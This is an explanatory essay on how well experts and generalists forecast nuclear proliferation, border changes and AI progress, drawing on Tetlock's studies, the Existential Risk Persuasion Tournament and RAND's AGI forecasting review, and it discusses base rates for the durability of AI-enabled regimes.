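Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For each of 21 possible nuclear powers, they estimated the probability that the country would openly declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes. Participants counted as experts if they had worked or written on the topic, and the rest were well-educated generalists. Participants spent only about a minute on each country.

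Tetlock and colleagues asked about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They avoided hopeless questions, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and very easy ones, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon. By 2022, three of the countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) had declared themselves nuclear powers, and nine of the 40 possible border changes had happened.

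The table gives the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. It includes two baselines. One gives every change a probability of zero. The other gives every change the same probability, equal to how often such changes happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and period | Predict no change | Use the actual rate | Non-experts | Experts |
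|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts' error was half that of the better baseline. In five-year forecasts, their error only matched the baseline's, because so few countries had changed status that there was little to predict. Border experts did no better than non-experts. Both groups' error on borders was about a third lower than the better baseline's at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

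Errors grow over longer periods partly because more changes happen. A measure that allows for this is, roughly, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same researchers' reply to commentators, reports that nuclear experts scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while the generalists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, the score fell from 86% to 75%.

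The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. For example, a country that builds a nuclear weapon needs known technology and a government willing to face sanctions. But borders change for many local reasons, and no expert can follow every dispute.

The experts' success in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons depends on only three countries in a fairly peaceful period. They gave Iran an average chance of 52%, not far below the 71% to 75% they gave the three countries that did declare nuclear weapons. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all acquired nuclear weapons, everyone's errors rose sharply and the experts' advantage shrank, though it didn't disappear.

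### What a quiet decade shows about catastrophe

In 1997, the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within the next ten years. The nuclear experts gave 5% on average, and the non-experts gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts' average error would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the non-experts. We can't tell from the outcome whether the experts judged the danger correctly or the world was lucky.

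Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem. In the 2024 study described in the previous section, sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and concerned experts gave 20%. If each group's yearly risk is constant and a reader starts out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right, ten years without a catastrophe should raise the reader's probability that the sceptics are right from 50% to about 51%. The sceptics would have the better score, but those ten years would provide almost no evidence for their view.

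The 1997 group also made forecasts for 50 and 100 years. For nuclear use within a century, experts gave 40% and non-experts 42%, so knowing which group was more accurate over 25 years doesn't help a reader choose between these forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores to estimate how quickly accuracy would fade. The curves suggest that border forecasts would become no better than answering 50% to everything soon after 50 years, while nuclear experts would still beat that score after 100 years. But each curve extrapolates from results for only three time periods, the longest being 25 years.

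People also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years implies a 67% chance over 25. Participants who gave at least 10% for five years mostly gave a lower figure for 25 years than a constant risk would imply. Survey answers about the distant future may therefore be too low even if people judge the next few years well.

### How the 2022 tournament forecasters did on AI

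The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a more recent test. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the AI advances that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
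|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups, especially the superforecasters, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But both were too optimistic about green energy, so forecasters don't always underestimate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In these examples, the experts expected faster progress on both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on energy. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were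 about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers made the forecasts much more accurate, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

The Institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found no consistent relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. This is weak evidence either way, because the 38 questions also covered energy, weapons and disease, and someone could have scored well overall while being badly wrong about AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists.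 Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Why skill at predicting capabilities may not carry over

Even a perfect record of predicting AI benchmark results would be weak evidence that a forecaster could predict how long an AI-run regime would last. Forecasters can check their benchmark predictions within months and learn from their mistakes, but nobody has had that practice with AI-run regimes.

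Predicting whether a country will build nuclear weapons and predicting whether it will keep them can require different skills. South Africa built several and then dismantled them, so a forecaster who correctly predicted that it would build them could still have been wrong about whether it would keep them. The 25-year study tested only predictions of whether countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, not how long they would remain so.

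Success at predicting that things will stay the same doesn't show that they will be permanent either. Someone who predicted no change on all 40 border questions would have been right about 31 of them after 25 years, which implies that each border had about a 1% chance of changing per year. At that rate, a border would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. The researchers picked borders that seemed likely to change, so an average border would do better, but a good 25-year record is compatible with almost certain change over a thousand years.

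### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reviews current methods for predicting when AGI will arrive. According to the report, language models drafted most of the text, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the drafts. The researchers corrected some plausible but false references, and they acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. The review is therefore most useful as a guide to other people's research.

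Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival date until AGI arrives, but earlier attempts to predict AI's progress aren't encouraging. An analysis of 95 predictions found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or those in past predictions that had failed.

Influential forecasting models usually come from one person or a small team. According to the review, outside researchers also haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Estimates of some inputs, such as how much computation the human brain performs, differ by factors of ten or more, so two careful people could use the same model and forecast very different dates.

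Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling regularly. Chip companies began using the trend to plan their research, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A prediction that AGI will arrive soon could have a similar effect by attracting money and researchers.

A warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts, as Jedlička suggested about gradual disempowerment. In 1963, President Kennedy suggested that 25 or more countries might eventually have nuclear weapons. Governments agreed a treaty against their spread in 1968, and by 2023 only nine countries had them. The warning may have been wrong, or it may have helped persuade governments to act. A warning about permanent dictatorship would also look wrong if people listened and prevented it. A forecast conditional on a particular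 law or treaty avoids this problem.

### Planning without trusting the dates

RAND recommends using AGI forecasts to decide which situations to prepare for, and warns against planning around a single date. Military planners already do this when they prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They prepare because such a conflict is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to deal with at short notice.

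The review also recommends deciding in advance which events should make a government change its plans. For example, officials should reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far away if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or has automated more than half of AI research. For irreversible outcomes, these triggers have to come early, because a government that waits until AI runs most of its police force may act too late.

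As with scenario planning, a government with a limited budget still needs some idea of how likely each situation is. But a plan that works whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2045 is less likely to fail because a forecast got the date wrong.

Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards an earlier arrival of AGI. RAND's review rates this shift as a highly robust signal but gives specific dates a low rating. The ratings measure only whether different sources agree, and forecasters could all be overreacting to the same recent progress. The tournament results support the general direction, since AI improved faster than most participants expected.

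Correctly predicting the direction of a change doesn't establish that the result will be permanent, though. If AI cut the yearly chance of a dictatorship's collapse from 1% to 0.1%, a forecaster who had predicted greater stability would be right, but dictatorships would still last only a thousand years on average.

### Wide ranges, base rates and an unprecedented technology

The forecasters' mistakes are a reason to avoid extreme probabilities. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score could have allowed for a 10% chance that their picture of AI progress was wrong. If they had put the chance of gold at 50% in that case, their overall estimate would have been about 7%, which is still too low but about three times as high.

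Simple rules have performed well, so forecasters have reason to start with a base rate or a trend where one exists, and to move away from it only for a specific reason. The nuclear experts did this well, giving most countries very low probabilities and high ones only to a few with active weapons programmes and strong motives.

RAND argues that comparisons with the past are of limited use because AGI has no precedent. For example, the usual reasons dictatorships fall may not apply if AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials. Tetlock and colleagues answer a similar argument by saying that anyone who ignores past records completely must be certain that a sudden break has made them worthless. Few people could justify that certainty about AGI.

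An analyst can instead give some weight to both possibilities. If a dictatorship's yearly chance of falling is equally likely to stay at 1% or drop to practically zero, it has a 68% chance of lasting a century, compared with 37% if the yearly chance is sure to stay at 1%.

But an unprecedented technology could also make governments less stable, for example by giving rebels new weapons or causing accidents that discredit the ruler. Suppose the analyst keeps the 50% chance that the old rate still applies, but splits the rest equally between practically no risk of collapse and a 5% annual risk. The chance of lasting a century falls from 68% to 43%, only slightly above the old base rate.
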